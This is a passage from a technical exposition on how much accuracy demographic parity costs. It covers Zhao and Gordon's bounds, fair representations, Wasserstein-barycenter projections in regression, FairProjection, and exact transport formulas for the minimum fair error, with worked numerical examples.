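| Bayes | 2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Best fair | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Best fair | 2 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

For the best fair classifier, the distances in the last column add up to exactly 0.28. The other 0.28 of its summed error comes from errors that cancel, 0.12 in group 1 and 0.16 in group 2.

No formula that uses only the base rates can give a higher bound. A noiseless population with base rates of 0.62 and 0.34 has a fair classifier whose error rates add up to exactly 0.28, so a higher bound would be false for that population. A better bound needs more information, and the exact formulas of 2020 to 2023 account for noise by using the whole distribution of scores.

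The theorem can still prove a positive cost when there is little noise. Subtracting the Bayes error from the bound on the overall error gives

cost of fairness ≥ min(p₁, p₂) × |β₁ − β₂| − Bayes error.

Suppose the two scores in the example were 0.99 and 0.02 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. The base rates would be 0.602 and 0.214, half their difference would be 0.194, and the Bayes error would be 0.016. Parity would therefore reduce accuracy by at least 0.194 − 0.016 = 0.178. The actual reduction, which comes from accepting half of the low scorers in group 2, would be 0.192. With the original scores, the same formula gives 0.14 − 0.16, which is negative.

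### Learned representations

Zhao and Gordon were mainly interested in *fair representations*. A representation is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a person's features into new variables on which other people can train classifiers. If the new variables have the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that uses only them satisfies demographic parity. A data owner could release such a representation without trusting the people who use it.

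The bound applies to every classifier built on such a representation. If the representation is only approximately fair, the *data-processing inequality* limits the parity gap. It states that processing data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. For total variation distance the proof is short. The inputs that a classifier accepts form an event, so the parity gap is at most the total variation distance between the groups' representations. A lottery doesn't change this, because it only averages over such events. Writing TV for that distance, we get

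e₁ + e₂ ≥ |β₁ − β₂| − TV.

TV also measures how well someone could guess a person's group from the representation. Zhao's lecture slides *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) derive the error rate of the best guess when both groups are equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to name the group in which that representation is more common, and its error rate is 1/2 − TV/2. If the best guesser is wrong 40% of the time, TV is 0.2. With base rates of 0.62 and 0.34, any classifier built on that representation has error rates on the two groups that add up to at least 0.08.

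Zhao and Gordon proved two more versions of the bound, with other measures of distance. The *Hellinger distance* H between distributions P and Q is given by H² = 1 − Σ√(P(z)Q(z)), with the sum over all values z. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* is the square root of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of P and Q from their equal mixture. If d is either distance, and d(representations) is no larger than d(labels), then

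e₁ + e₂ ≥ ½ × (d(labels) − d(representations))²,

where both distances are between the two groups.

The proof again goes from one group's labels to its predictions, across to the other group's predictions, and on to that group's labels. Both distances satisfy the triangle inequality and the data-processing inequality. Their squares are at most the total variation distance (with logarithms to base 2 for Jensen-Shannon), so the distance between labels and predictions within a group is at most the square root of the error rate. This gives

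d(labels) ≤ √e₁ + d(representations) + √e₂.

Since (√e₁ + √e₂)² is at most 2(e₁ + e₂), moving d(representations) to the left and squaring gives the result.

The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger bounds are much weaker than the total variation bound when the representation is exactly fair. For the base rates in the two-group example, they are 0.029 and 0.020, compared with 0.28 for total variation.

Hellinger bounds can be stronger than the total variation bound when the representation is only approximately fair. Suppose nobody in one group has the positive label and 10% of the other group do, and the representation is a single yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for 45% of one group and 55% of the other. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.1 for both the labels and the representation, so the total variation bound is zero. The Hellinger distance is 0.227 for the labels but only 0.071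 for the representation, because it gives more weight to differences in the probability of rare events. The Hellinger bound is about 0.012, which is small but enough to rule out a perfect classifier.

Zhao and Gordon also looked for something that fair representations do achieve, and proposed *accuracy parity*, the requirement that error rates be equal across groups. They proved that, for a classifier that applies the same rule to both groups, the difference between the error rates is at most the sum of

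- the lowest error rates that group-specific rules could reach in the two groups,
- the total variation distance between the groups' features (or representations), and
- the share of people for whom the best rules for the two groups disagree, in whichever group this share is smaller.

Making the representations more alike reduces the total variation term, but the whole sum can never fall below the difference in base rates. The theorem holds for every such classifier, including one that rejects everybody and so has error rates equal to the base rates. If the representation is exactly fair, the total variation term is zero, and the other terms must add up to at least the difference in base rates. When base rates are far apart, the theorem therefore can't guarantee anything close to accuracy parity.

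### The Adult experiment

Zhao and Gordon tested their predictions on the UCI Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The training set has 30,162 people and the test set has 15,060, and men make up 67.3% of the data. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.197.

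The baseline was a neural network with three hidden layers. For the fair versions, the researchers added an *adversary*, a small network trained to predict a person's gender from the main network's last hidden layer. The main network is trained to predict income while making the adversary fail, by minimizing the income prediction loss minus a weight times the adversary's loss. This objective resembles Menon and Williamson's label risk minus λ times the group risk. The last column below subtracts the measured parity gap from 0.197.

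| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of error rates | Difference in error rates | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

As the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.028, the summed error rose from 0.275 to 0.360. These results are consistent with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon concluded, but the baseline's summed error was already above 0.197, the most the bound requires at any level of fairness. A network could have reached exact parity with no additional errors, and its summed error would still have been well above the bound. The experiment therefore can't show how tight the bound is.

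It also isn't clear how much of the increase was unavoidable. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the parity gap by only 0.004 but added 0.065 to the summed error. We can get the same gap with less error by using the network with weight 5 but predicting a low income for a randomly chosen eighth of people, regardless of the network's output. This shrinks the gap by an eighth, to 0.028. Predicting a low income for everyone has error rates of 0.310 and 0.113, which add up to 0.423, so the summed error of the mixture is 7/8 × 0.295 + 1/8 × 0.423 = 0.311. Sampling error aside, at least 0.049 of the 0.360 was therefore due to poor training rather than fairness.

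The results for accuracy parity are weaker. The difference between men's and women's error rates changed little, and it rose again at the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing, and attribute the slow pace to noise and to differences between the best rules for the two groups. A conference reviewer found it unusual that a row added to the table during review continued the pattern for error but not for accuracy parity. This is consistent with the theorem, because its upper limit on the difference is never below 0.197 on these data.

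### The same argument for numerical predictions

If a bank predicts incomes instead of deciding on loans, the size of each error matters, and total variation distance does not measure it. Zhao therefore used a Wasserstein distance.

For p ≥ 1, let εₚ be the p-th root of the average of |prediction − outcome|ᵖ within a group. For p = 1 this is the mean absolute error, and for p = 2 it is the root of the mean squared error. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, then

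εₚ(group 1) + εₚ(group 2) ≥ Wₚ(outcomes in group 1, outcomes in group 2).

The proof has the same steps as before. Predictions and outcomes within a group form a coupling, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest transport cost of any coupling, so εₚ is at least the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. The triangle inequality then combines the groups' bounds. If the predictions are only approximately fair, the Wasserstein distance between the groups' prediction distributions is subtracted from the right-hand side, as the parity gap was before.

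For p = 1, the theorem includes the bound for classification, because when every outcome is 0 or 1, W1 is the difference in base rates and the mean absolute error of a yes-or-no prediction is its error rate. In general, the two groups' mean absolute errors add up to at least the difference between the groups' average outcomes, and their mean squared errors add up to at least half the square of that difference.

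Zhao uses an example to show that the bound is sharp. The features have the same normal distribution in both groups, and a score s computed from them has mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is s − 1 in one group and s + 1 in the other, so the W2 distance between the outcome distributions is 2. Predicting s for everyone is fair, because s has the same distribution in both groups, and the prediction is always off by 1. The two groups' root mean squared errors therefore add up to 2, which equals the bound. A predictor that knew the group could predict every outcome perfectly if it didn't have to be fair, so for that predictor the fairness requirement causes all of the error. For a predictor that doesn't know the group, s already minimizes mean squared error, so the requirement adds no error.

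For more than two groups, Zhao suggests averaging the bounds for all pairs. This is simple but can give a weaker bound than looking for one common distribution. Suppose every outcome is 0 in two groups and 1 in two others. Four of the six pairs have a distance of 1, and each group belongs to three pairs, so averaging shows only that the four mean absolute errors add up to at least 4/3. A fair predictor's errors add up to at least 2, because the four groups split into two pairs of a group of zeros and a group of ones, and the errors in each pair add up to at least 1 whatever distribution the predictor uses.

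Noise weakens the regression bound too. In the two-group example, with the label as a 0 or 1 outcome, W2 is √0.28, or about 0.53. The best unconstrained prediction for each person is their Bayes score, with root mean squared errors of 0.34 in group 1 and 0.38 in group 2. These add up to about 0.73, which already exceeds W2, so the bound again does not show that fairness increases error.

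## Projection to fairness in regression, 2020

Zhao's regression bound couldn't show that parity increases error in the two-group example because it compares predictions with noisy outcomes. Comparing predictions with Bayes scores removes the noise and leads to an exact formula for how much demographic parity increases mean squared error. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) proved this formula in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen and colleagues found it independently in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*.

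For a numerical outcome such as income, a person's Bayes score is the average outcome among people with the same features and group. It is the best unconstrained prediction under squared error. When the outcome is 0 or 1, it is the same probability as before.

### Repairing the features

Researchers were already moving group distributions together before 2020. Le Gouic and colleagues cite 2019 work by Jiang and colleagues that adjusts a classifier's scores using a W1 barycenter. Earlier methods altered the features instead. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed keeping the labels and altering the features until nobody could predict a person's group from them. Any classifier that uses only the altered features is then guaranteed to satisfy parity, as with a fair representation.

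For a single numerical feature, such as an exam result, the method works by rank. If the 70th percentile is 80 points in one group and 60 in the other, a person at the 70th percentile of either group gets 70 points. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, pointed out that this moves both groups to their barycenter for squared W2. They also tried to justify the choice by bounding the accuracy it costs. If the Bayes score changes by at most K for each unit of distance between features, then

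error rate after repair − Bayes error ≤ 2√2 · K · √(p₁W2²(X₁, ν) + p₂W2²(X₂, ν)),

where X₁ and X₂ are the groups' feature distributions and ν is their common distribution after the repair. The idea of the proof is simple. Repair changes the Bayes classifier's decision about a person only if 1/2 lies between the scores that go with the old and new features. The extra error, |2η − 1|, is then at most twice the change in the score, and the change in the score is at most K times the distance moved. The barycenter is the ν that makes the right-hand side smallest.

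The bound requires the score to depend on the features in the same way in both groups, although del Barrio and colleagues state the theorem without this condition. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical feature distributions, and everyone in group 1 has the positive label while nobody in group 2 does. The repair leaves the features unchanged, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero. But a classifier that uses only the features is wrong half the time, while one that also uses the group can classify everyone correctly.

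Even where it holds, this is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that any loss is necessary. It can also be very loose, since groups may differ in features unrelated to the outcome. If two groups have very different postcodes but the same distribution of Bayes scores, repairing the postcodes changes them a lot even though the best predictions already have the same distribution in both groups. Adjusting the scores instead of the features avoids these unnecessary changes.

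### The cost in squared error

Let g be any prediction, η the Bayes score and Y the outcome. The proof has three steps, and the first is Pythagoras' theorem for averages:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − η)²] + E[(g − η)²].

The cross term is zero because, among people with the same features and group, outcomes average to η and the prediction carries no further information about them. The first term on the right is the error of the best unconstrained predictor, so the excess error of g equals the mean squared distance between g and the Bayes score.

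Within a group s, the Bayes scores and the predictions form a coupling of their distributions, μₛ and νₛ. As in Zhao's proof, the average squared distance of a coupling is at least the squared Wasserstein distance, so

E[(g − η)² | group s] ≥ W2²(μₛ, νₛ).

The last step uses fairness. For numerical predictions, demographic parity means that the whole distribution of predictions is the same in every group, and equal averages are not enough. All the νₛ are therefore one distribution ν, and with pₛ for the population share of group s,

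cost of fairness ≥ Σ pₛW2²(μₛ, ν) ≥ the smallest value of Σ pₛW2²(μₛ, ν′) over all distributions ν′.

The distribution that achieves the smallest value is the barycenter of the groups' score distributions, weighted by group size.

A predictor can reach this bound by moving each group's scores onto the barycenter with the optimal transport plan and predicting, for each person, the value their score is moved to. Every group then has the barycenter as its distribution of predictions, so the predictor is fair. Because the plan is optimal, the predictor's mean squared distance from the Bayes score within each group equals the squared W2 distance between that group's score distribution and the barycenter. The inequalities therefore become equalities, and the smallest increase in mean squared error that fairness requires is the weighted sum of these squared distances.

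On the real line, the best plan matches people by rank and the barycenter averages quantile functions. This gives an explicit formula. If Fₛ is the cumulative distribution function of the Bayes scores in group s, so that Fₛ(η) is a person's rank within their group, the best fair prediction is

g*(x, s) = Σₜ pₜFₜ⁻¹(Fₛ(η(x, s))).

In words, we find the person's rank in their own group, look up the score at that rank in every group, and average these scores, weighted by group size. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. If two job candidates from different groups are each at the 70th percentile of predicted market pay in their own group, they get the same salary, which lies between their two predicted market salaries. The order of candidates within each group doesn't change.

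With two groups the cost has a short form. At each rank, the groups' scores differ by some amount d. A member of group 1 moves by p₂d and a member of group 2 by p₁d, so the average squared move is p₁p₂²d² + p₂p₁²d² = p₁p₂d². Averaging over ranks gives

cost of fairness = p₁p₂W2²(μ₁, μ₂).

The smaller group's predictions move further. If group 1 is 5% of the population, its predictions move 95% of the way to the majority's, and its mean squared error rises 361 times as much as the majority's. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, discuss using other weights to change this. Equal weights move both groups' predictions halfway, but here they would raise the increase in mean squared error over the whole population from 0.0475 to 0.25 times the squared distance.

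### Ties and lotteries

The lower bound holds without any assumption about the distributions, but the explicit formula requires every person to have a definite rank. Both 2020 papers therefore assume that the Bayes scores in each group have a density. Ties then have probability zero, and the fair prediction is a deterministic function of the features and the group. Chzhen and Schreuder make only the weaker assumption that no single score has positive probability.

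When many people share a score, random tie-breaking can replace the assumption. Their shared score covers a range of ranks, and each person draws a rank from this range at random. Le Gouic and colleagues show that the resulting randomized predictor is optimal. The algorithm in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* similarly adds a tiny random number to every estimated score before ranking.

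The two-group example has only two scores, so it needs the lottery.

| Rank within the group | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Next 40% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Highest 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

So the barycenter has mass 0.4 at 0.2, 0.4 at 0.55 and 0.2 at 0.9. In group 1, a person with a score of 0.9 gets the prediction 0.55 with probability 2/3 and otherwise keeps 0.9. In group 2, a person with a score of 0.2 gets 0.55 with probability 1/2 and otherwise keeps 0.2.

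The groups' scores differ by 0.7 over 40% of the ranks, so the squared W2 distance is 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.196. Parity raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by a quarter of this, 0.049. Without the parity constraint, the lowest error is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.132, so with it the lowest is 0.181.

Without a lottery, the lender would do much worse. As with yes-or-no decisions, the shares of the two groups do not match, so the only fair predictor would give everyone the same number. The best such number is the overall base rate, 0.48, and using it costs 0.118 instead of 0.049. (An irrelevant feature with enough different values, such as a long account number, could take the place of the lottery.)

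### What base rates show about the cost

Squared W2 distance splits into two parts. As Xu and Strohmer show in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared W2 distance that remains after shifting both distributions to mean zero. The average Bayes score in a group is its average outcome β, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the base rate. Dropping the second part therefore gives

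cost of fairness ≥ p₁p₂(β₁ − β₂)².

In the two-group example this is 0.25 × 0.28² = 0.0196, which is 40% of the true increase in squared error. So a difference in base rates alone proves that parity increases squared error, however noisy the labels are. No such formula exists for the error rate. When group 2 had scores of 0.55 and 0.025 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the base rates stayed at 0.62 and 0.34, but parity added no classification errors, even though it increased squared error by 0.021.

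Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on data about 1,994 US communities, where the task is to predict the violent crime rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups are 970 communities with a larger share of black residents and 1,024 with a smaller one, and their average crime rates are 0.35 and 0.13. By the simple bound, exact parity must raise the mean squared error by at least 0.25 × 0.22², or about 0.012. A random forest's error rose from 0.020 to 0.033 after the projection to fairness, an increase of 0.013. If the forest was close to the Bayes score, very little of this increase was avoidable. The comparison is rough, because the forest is only an estimate and the projection reduced the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions from 0.45 to 0.08 without eliminating it.

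The first two steps of the proof do not use parity, so Le Gouic and colleagues extend the result to any requirement that depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group. The loss of accuracy is then the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the groups' score distributions to a permitted set of prediction distributions. Suppose a lender must equalize only the average prediction. The most accurate way to do this is to shift each group's scores by a constant, and the loss of accuracy is exactly p₁p₂(β₁ − β₂)², or 0.0196 in the example. The highest prediction in group 2 would then be 1.04, which is allowed in regression but is not a valid probability. Equalized odds is outside this framework because it depends on the labels as well as the predictions.

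Xu and Strohmer prove that the barycenter still describes the best fair prediction when outcomes have several dimensions, such as a person's income and hours of work together. But people can no longer be ranked in a single order, so there is no quantile formula. Xu and Strohmer approximate the transport with maps that only shift and linearly rescale the data, which is exact if each group's scores have a normal distribution.

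### Partial fairness

A lender that will accept some unfairness can stop part of the way to the barycenter. Chzhen and Schreuder calculated how much this saves. They define the unfairness U of a predictor as the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances from its group distributions to any common distribution. By the theorem, the unfairness of the Bayes score equals the full cost of parity, so the two quantities are on the same scale. If a predictor may keep at most a fraction α of this unfairness, the lowest possible cost is

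(1 − √α)² × the full cost.

The lower bound comes from the triangle inequality. Let f be a predictor with unfairness of at most αU, where U is the unfairness of the Bayes score. Let νₛ be the distribution of f in group s and ν the barycenter of these distributions. Then

√(Σ pₛW2²(μₛ, ν)) ≤ √(Σ pₛW2²(μₛ, νₛ)) + √(Σ pₛW2²(νₛ, ν)).

The left-hand side is at least √U, because no common distribution is closer to the groups' scores than their barycenter. The middle term is at most the square root of the excess error of f, and the last term is at most √(αU). Rearranging gives an excess error of at least (1 − √α)²U.

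The predictor that reaches this value is a weighted average of the Bayes score and the best fair prediction:

f(x, s) = √α · η(x, s) + (1 − √α) · g*(x, s).

Each person's prediction moves a fraction 1 − √α of the way along its path to the barycenter. The squared distance moved is (1 − √α)² times the full squared distance, and the squared distance remaining is α times the full squared distance.

| Unfairness that remains (α) | Share of the full cost | Cost in the two-group example |
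|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last steps towards parity reduce accuracy by far the most. Halving the unfairness causes less than 9% of the accuracy loss that removing it entirely would, and a lender that leaves 1% of the unfairness in place avoids 19% of that loss.

Part of this steepness comes from squaring. Xu and Strohmer, who independently proved that the same path is optimal, measure disparity by the average W2 distance between pairs of groups, without the square, and describe the resulting frontier as linear. The distance between the groups is proportional to √α, and the root mean squared distance from the Bayes score is proportional to 1 − √α, so equal reductions in disparity add equal amounts to the distance from the Bayes score.

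The choice of measure also matters because unfairness can fall without narrowing the parity gap. With α = 1/4 in the two-group example, the predictions that would move to 0.55 under exact fairness move only halfway, to 0.725 in group 1 and 0.375 in group 2. This cuts the unfairness by three quarters. But if the lender accepts everyone whose prediction is above 1/2, it still accepts 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so the parity gap remains 0.4.

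del Barrio and colleagues had already noticed the problem when partially repairing features. Suppose that one group's values are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and the other's between −11 and −10. After both groups have moved 95% of the way to their barycenter, their values still do not overlap, so anyone can tell from a person's value which group they belong to. Total variation distance, which is what limits the parity gap of later classifiers, has not changed at all.

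Their alternative is a random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and keeps the original one otherwise. This multiplies the total variation distance between the groups by at most 1 − λ. Applied to predictions in the two-group example with λ = 1/2, it reduces the parity gap at the threshold of 1/2 from 0.4 to 0.2 and adds 0.0245 to the mean squared error. Moving every prediction halfway to its repaired value adds only half as much error, 0.012, but leaves that gap unchanged. Which procedure is better depends on whether people will use the predictions as numbers or turn them into decisions.

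### From squared error to classification errors

Imposing parity lowers the lender's accuracy by 0.12, as we found earlier, not by 0.049. Le Gouic and colleagues warn that their theorem does not give the loss in accuracy.

The theorem applies to classifiers because the mean squared error equals the error rate when predictions and labels are both 0 or 1. However, it measures the excess over the squared error of the Bayes score, which can take values like 0.9, rather than over the error rate of the best unconstrained classifier, which can output only 0 or 1.

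In the two-group example, the smallest average squared distance from the Bayes scores among yes-or-no decisions with equal acceptance rates is 0.148, at an acceptance rate of 0.6. Adding the Bayes score's squared error, 0.132, gives 0.28, which is the correct fair error. The Bayes error is 0.16, so fairness accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.148. The other 0.028 comes from rounding scores to decisions, which the lender would do even without a fairness constraint.

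The barycenter formula, which lets predictions be any number, differs even more from the classification cost, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. In the population with scores of 0.55 and 0.025 in group 2, parity raises the squared error but not the classification error. The classification cost can also be the larger of the two. Suppose two groups are equal in size, with a score of 0.55 for everyone in group 1 and 0.45 for everyone in group 2. Parity then raises the squared error by only 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. But the Bayes classifier accepts all of group 1 and none of group 2, and any classifier with equal acceptance rates has an error rate at least 0.05 higher, which is 20 times the increase in squared error.

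If requiring parity does not increase squared error in regression, it does not reduce accuracy in classification either, because the groups have the same distribution of Bayes scores and the Bayes classifier already satisfies parity. In general, though, classification needs its own formula, which uses W1 in place of squared W2.

### Projection by information

Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, define the closest fair predictor using *f-divergences* instead of squared distance. These are a family of measures that compare probabilities by their ratios. If a trained model gives class c the probability b(c) and a fair model gives it h(c), the divergence for that person is Σ b(c)f(h(c)/b(c)), summed over the classes, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their method, FairProjection, searches for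 the model with the smallest average divergence from the trained model among those that meet the fairness constraint.

The solution multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the constraint. When labels are binary, the model uses group membership, the constraint is demographic parity and the divergence is Kullback-Leibler, every member of a group has their odds of a positive label multiplied by the same number, so the computer only has to find one number per group. The general method also handles many classes, overlapping groups and equalized odds. Alghamdi and colleagues ran it on data from more than a million Brazilian students.

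Parity is a weaker condition here than in the barycenter theorem. FairProjection treats the model's output as the probability of a random decision, so parity constrains only the average output in each group. In the two-group example, starting from the Bayes scores, the solution for exact parity divides the odds in group 1 by about 2.55 and multiplies the odds in group 2 by the same number.

| Bayes score | After projection, group 1 | After projection, group 2 |
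|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Both groups now have an average score of 0.50, but if the lender accepts everyone with a score above 1/2, the acceptance rates are still 60% and 20%. If it instead accepts each applicant with probability equal to their score, it satisfies parity and has an error rate of 0.32, compared with a fair error of 0.28.

The difference arises because the divergence measures changes to the probabilities, not wrong decisions. Drawing decisions at random from the unchanged Bayes scores would give an error rate of 0.264, above the Bayes error of 0.16. Minimizing the divergence therefore gives neither the lowest error rate under parity nor a formula for it.

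## The exact minimum error under demographic parity, 2020 to 2023

Squared distances and divergences measure how much a score changes, but a classification error depends on whether the score ends up on the wrong side of the lender's threshold. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) connected score changes to classification errors by letting the threshold vary, which led to W1 instead of W2.

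### Counting changed decisions

Suppose the lender picks a threshold τ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone with a score above it. If a repair moves a person's score from 0.2 to 0.55, the decision changes only if τ falls between them, which has probability 0.35. So the chance of a changed decision equals the distance the score moves. The expected share of changed decisions in a group is the average distance its scores move, and the smallest possible value of that average is W1.

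Jiang and colleagues proved that W1 also equals the parity gap averaged over all thresholds:

W1(μ₁, μ₂) = ∫₀¹ |P(η > τ | group 1) − P(η > τ | group 2)| dτ.

In the two-group example, the gap is 0.4 when τ is between 0.2 and 0.9 and zero otherwise, so W1 is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. This equals the difference in base rates because group 1's scores are at least as high as group 2's at every rank. If group 1's scores were higher at some ranks and lower at others, W1 would exceed that difference.

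The researchers wanted scores with the same distribution in every group, which they call *strong demographic parity*. A lender with such scores can raise or lower its threshold later and still accept the groups at equal rates. To change as few decisions as possible, they move each group's scores to the W1 barycenter of the groups' score distributions, weighted by group size. In the example, this changes 14% of decisions, averaged over thresholds.

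But some changed decisions add more errors than others. With two equally large groups, each group's distribution is a W1 barycenter, so the lender can give group 2 the scores of group 1, or the reverse. At a threshold of 1/2, either choice changes the decision for 20% of the population. With the first, the lender accepts people who have a 0.2 chance of repaying, which adds 0.12 to the error rate. With the second, the lender rejects people who have a 0.9 chance, which adds 0.16.

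W1 also doesn't distinguish between some partial repairs. Jiang and colleagues showed that a lender who wants to stop short of parity should move each group's scores along a shortest path to the barycenter, and W1 has many shortest paths. Moving every score halfway follows one of these paths, and the random repair of del Barrio and colleagues follows another, so both change the same number of decisions, averaged over thresholds.

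### The minimum error as a transport problem

Xian, Yin and Zhao found an exact formula for the minimum error rate under demographic parity. It applies to randomized classifiers that use group membership, with any number of groups and classes and any amount of label noise.

The first step of the proof is to put scores and decisions in the same space. With k classes, a person's Bayes score is a vector η = (η₁, …, ηₖ) of class probabilities. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, which stands for the decision to predict class j. The L1 distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences in each position, so

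‖η − eⱼ‖₁ = (1 − ηⱼ) + (sum of the other probabilities) = 2(1 − ηⱼ).

Predicting class j for this person is wrong with probability 1 − ηⱼ, which is half the L1 distance between the person's scores and that decision. For example, with scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second class is at distance 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.6, and predicting it is wrong with probability 0.8. A classifier's error rate is therefore half the average L1 distance between scores and decisions.

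If the classifier's predictions in group s have a fixed distribution qₛ over the classes, then the group's scores, with distribution μₛ, and the decisions form a coupling of μₛ and qₛ. The error rate in the group is therefore at least ½W1(μₛ, qₛ), with L1 as the distance. The lender can reach this bound by using an optimal transport plan, which specifies what share of the people with each score should go to each class. The lender draws each person's class at random, using the shares for their score as the probabilities.

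Zhao and Gordon's proof also used a coupling, but between labels and predictions. The best such coupling may require knowing who will repay, so in general no classifier can implement it, and their result is only an inequality. A coupling between scores and decisions uses only what the lender knows, so a classifier can implement it.

Parity requires all the qₛ to be the same distribution q, which the lender is free to choose. Hence

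fair error = the smallest value of Σ pₛ · ½W1(μₛ, q) over all distributions q on the k classes.

This is a W1 barycenter problem with the restriction that q puts mass only on actual decisions. With two classes, we can write the score as a single number again and drop the factor of ½, because a decision of 1 is then at distance 1 − η from the score and a decision of 0 is at distance η. Without the restriction, the barycenter in the two-group example has an average distance of 0.14 from the groups' scores, which no classifier can have as its error rate because it is below the Bayes error.

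If each group may have its own qₛ, the same expression gives the Bayes error. If the qₛ may differ by up to a tolerance, it gives the minimum error at that tolerance, so one formula describes the whole trade-off between accuracy and parity. The accuracy lost by requiring exact parity is the difference between the minimum error with equal qₛ and the Bayes error.

### The 2019 bound as a special case

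On noiseless data every score vector is one of the eⱼ. Any two different eⱼ are at L1 distance 2, so half the transport cost is the share of people whose class has to change, which is the total variation distance. The fair error is the smallest weighted sum of total variation distances from a common distribution to the groups' label distributions. This is Zhao and Gordon's TV-Barycenter problem, with group sizes as weights. For two groups its value is min(p₁, p₂) times the total variation distance between their label distributions, as before.

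With noisy labels, the exact formula still implies their bound. Moving a distribution costs at least as much as moving its average, and the average score vector in a group is the group's label distribution. Therefore

½W1(μₛ, q) ≥ TV(labels in group s, q).

The bound uses only the average of each group's scores. In the two-group example, this reduces the lower limit on the overall error rate from 0.28 to 0.14.

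### Changing one decision at a time

The fair error can be calculated more directly when there are two classes. To move a group's acceptance rate away from the Bayes classifier's, the lender first changes the decisions about people whose scores η are nearest 1/2. Each change adds |2η − 1| expected errors.

In the two-group example the best common acceptance rate is 0.6, so the lender has to accept another 40% of group 2, at 0.6 expected errors each. Group 2 is half of the population, so the cost of fairness is

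0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The fair error is again 0.28, and the cost falls in a straight line to zero as the permitted parity gap rises to 0.4.

The line bends when the people affected have different scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 2, again with equal group sizes. The Bayes classifier accepts 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 2. The best fair classifier accepts half of each group by raising the threshold to 0.6 in group 1 and lowering it to 0.4 in group 2. All the people affected have scores within 0.1 of 1/2, so changing their decisions adds few errors. The error rises by only 0.0125, about a tenth of the increase in the two-group example, although the Bayes classifier's parity gap is more than half as large as in that example.

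With a tolerated gap of δ, the accuracy loss in this population is 0.2 × (0.25 − δ)². Closing half of the gap causes a quarter of the loss from closing it completely, because the lender first changes the decisions where approval and denial were almost equally likely to be correct.

We can also calculate the cost rank by rank. The best fair classifier accepts the same top share of every group, so it gives two people with the same rank in their own groups the same decision. If their scores η₁ and η₂ are both above 1/2 or both below it, neither decision has to change. If the scores are on opposite sides, the lender has to reverse one decision, and in the best case it reverses the one that adds fewer errors after weighting by group size. Such a rank contributes

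2 × min(p₁|η₁ − 1/2|, p₂|η₂ − 1/2|),

and averaging over all ranks gives the cost of fairness. The two-group example has scores of 0.9 and 0.2 at 40% of the ranks. Each contributes 2 × min(0.2, 0.15) = 0.3, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The share of ranks with scores on opposite sides is the parity gap of the Bayes classifier (leaving aside scores of exactly 1/2). No score is more than 1/2 away from the threshold, so

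cost of fairness ≤ min(p₁, p₂) × parity gap of the Bayes classifier.

The two sides are equal on noiseless data. If every score is at least m away from 1/2, the increase in error is at least 2m times the right-hand side. In the two-group example m is 0.3, so the increase is between 0.12 and 0.2. A positive gap alone proves only that the increase is positive, because the scores could all be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

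Noise can also change which group receives the extra errors. On noiseless data, the lender minimizes overall error by putting every error in the smaller group. But suppose that everyone in a group making up 90% of the population has a score of 0.55, and everyone in the other group has a score of 0. Accepting the minority would add 0.1 to the error rate, while rejecting the majority would add only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The most accurate fair classifier therefore rejects everybody, even though members of the majority are slightly more likely than not to repay. The W1 barycenter, which keeps the number of changed decisions low, leaves the majority's scores alone and so adds 0.1 to the error rate.

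### When parity is free

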